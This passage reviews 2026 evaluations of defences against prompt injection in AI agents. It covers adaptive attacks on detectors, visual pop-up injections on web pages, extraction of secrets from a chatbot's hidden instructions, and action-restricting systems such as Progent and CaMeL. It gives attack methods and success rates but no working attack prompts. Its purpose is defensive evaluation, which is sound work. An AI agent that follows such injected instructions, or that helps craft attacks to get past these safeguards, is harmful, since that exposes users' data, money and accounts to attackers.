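The AgentDojo results come from 80 test cases, so a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much computing each success would take. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which commit the agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen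 scenarios.

The search attack also received more feedback than many real attackers would, including the detectors' confidence scores. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker only a count of its successes and did not tell it which defence was in place. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the success of fixed attacks close to zero. The new attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0%, well below the 71% in the table, though the models also differ.

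### The harmful action has to come before the alarm

A detector can raise an alarm at any point in a task, so an evaluator has to decide whether the alarm came in time. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, published in November, built this into their success criterion:

```
compromise = 1  if the harmful action happens at some step s < α
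             0  otherwise
```

Here α is the step at which the defence first raises an alarm or blocks an action, or infinity if it never does either. The inequality is strict because the system withholds the action proposed at step α. The researchers also recorded two earlier stages, reaching the attacker's page and interacting with it.

Their benchmark has 360 pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in request, whose button leads somewhere harmful that a screenshot does not reveal. The harmful action is requesting a file, typing into the attacker's sign-in form or granting a permission. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can use its responses to revise the page's wording and appearance in up to ten rounds.

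The researchers tested two kinds of agent, both running the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. Browser agents receive a screenshot and a list of the page's clickable elements, while computer agents receive only a screenshot. The table shows how often browser agents completed the harmful action before any alarm. VPI-Bench is an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the harmful task openly.

| Defence | VPI-Bench pop-ups | New pages, fixed attack | New pages, adaptive attack |
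|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B (reads the page) | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (reads the screenshot) | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-context examples of caution | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Three of these defences looked perfect on the old pop-ups. For two of them, the change to less obvious pages caused most of the decline in their performance, before any attacker had adapted. SnapGuard is the clearest example of a defence that failed because attackers adapted. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent, but undefended agents failed almost as often under the fixed attack, so the average mainly shows that the defences added little.

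Measuring the stages of an attack separately helps to explain some of these results. On VPI-Bench, the undefended browser agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful action in only 35.1%, mostly because it could not finish tasks with several steps. Judging a defence by the agent's first wrong step can also understate its protection. With SnapGuard and the fixed attack, computer agents reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that included such a page, but SnapGuard raised an alarm each time before the agent interacted with it.

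Better detection can bring more false alarms. DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-agent runs on harmless pages. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, it stopped every fixed attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser agents. The study gave attackers only ten rounds, so it may understate what they can do. It also counted typing anything into the sign-in form as a compromise, which may overstate the harm somewhat.

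### A filter that never leaked

Detectors are models too, so they may also be persuaded to ignore their instructions. Developers can instead put the final decision in ordinary program code. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets, such as a login token. The attacks came directly from a user trying to extract the secrets, not through content an agent reads, and the chatbot took no actions.

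An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round and learned from the replies. Each reply received a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the bot's name or phrases from its instructions. The researchers recorded when each defence first reached a score of 0.9:

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
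| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority levels | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Output filter in program code | Not within 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not within 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, none of the first five configurations had scored above 0.7, so a test that stopped there would have made them look more robust than they were. The output filter blocked any reply containing a piece of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations with this filter three more times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

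The result is sound for this goal, but the goal was narrow. The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact pieces of known text, so a reply that conveyed a secret in another form could pass the filter without counting as a leak. The difference between the filter and the other defences is also smaller than the researchers suggest. When they removed the filter but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.1. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.3, so those defences also protected all three secrets. The lead researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing.

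Attackers who keep trying also succeed more often against models trained to resist injections in what they read. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Restricting actions from outside the model

Code can easily check for a fixed list of secrets, but rules for an agent's actions are harder to write because sending money or deleting a file is sometimes what the user wants. Several systems try to do this with a checkpoint between the model and its tools. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and ordinary code checks every call against them. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data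 came from and checks whether it may be used in each action.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that researchers had tested such defences mainly on fixed attacks, which had made the earlier defences look strong too. They proposed a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and can attack the whole arrangement, including the labels that mark data as trusted and the user who approves unusual actions. Evaluators should report four quantities:

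- how often the agent carries out the attacker's action
- how many user tasks it still completes, compared with an undefended agent
- how often it asks the user for approval
- how much extra computation the defence needs

For the first run, they tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the author of the rules. The adaptive attack tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action. These are averages over three runs:

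| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed, no defence | User tasks completed, Progent with standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

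Progent stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive attack is weaker evidence of its security, because it succeeded less often on average than the standard one. An attacker who chose the better of the two for each application would average a 4.8% success rate. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the injection less effective against the agent. They did not try a gradient attack or one that uses only permitted actions. The workspace tasks don't test Progent's security, since the attacks failed there even without it.

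The defence also made the agent less useful and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent was getting less done, but this cannot explain the whole effect. On Slack, completed user tasks fell by 56% and successful standard attacks by 81%. In banking, successful standard attacks fell by 90% with no loss of completed tasks.

### Do outside rules hold up better, and at what price?

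The available tests suggest that defences that enforce rules on an agent's actions resist adaptive attacks better than other defences, particularly when no model can loosen the rules after reading untrusted text. Of the five apparently strong defences that Ma and colleagues tested, only Progent withstood their adaptive attack. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent whose rules are fixed before it encounters an injection. An adaptive attacker never succeeded against it, but when a language model chose the rules, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. None of these tests involved as much effort as *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used hundreds of human attackers, so the advantage may shrink under stronger attacks.

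A safeguard outside the model is not enough if it only tries to recognise harmful text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work entirely through terminal commands. On a set of cases where attacks often worked, separate safety classifiers left the attack success rate at about 44%, while stricter instructions in the agent's prompt cut it from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, the attacks came from a prepared set of 56 scenarios, and adaptive attacks have usually beaten defences that rely on the prompt.

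How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the tasks used to test it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it depends on its initial plan, and Progent did because it is hard to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. Detectors such as PIGuard treated the helpful instructions as attacks, so the agents completed almost nothing.

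The shopping list shows why this problem is hard to avoid. A rule that lets the agent add items to the list also lets it add the pineapple. Tracking the data's source helps little, because the flour and eggs come from the same untrusted page as the pineapple. The user could prevent the attack by naming every ingredient in advance, but then there would be little reason to use an agent. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the content the agent read determine its actions. These are also the cases where someone writing a rule in advance knows least about what the agent should do.
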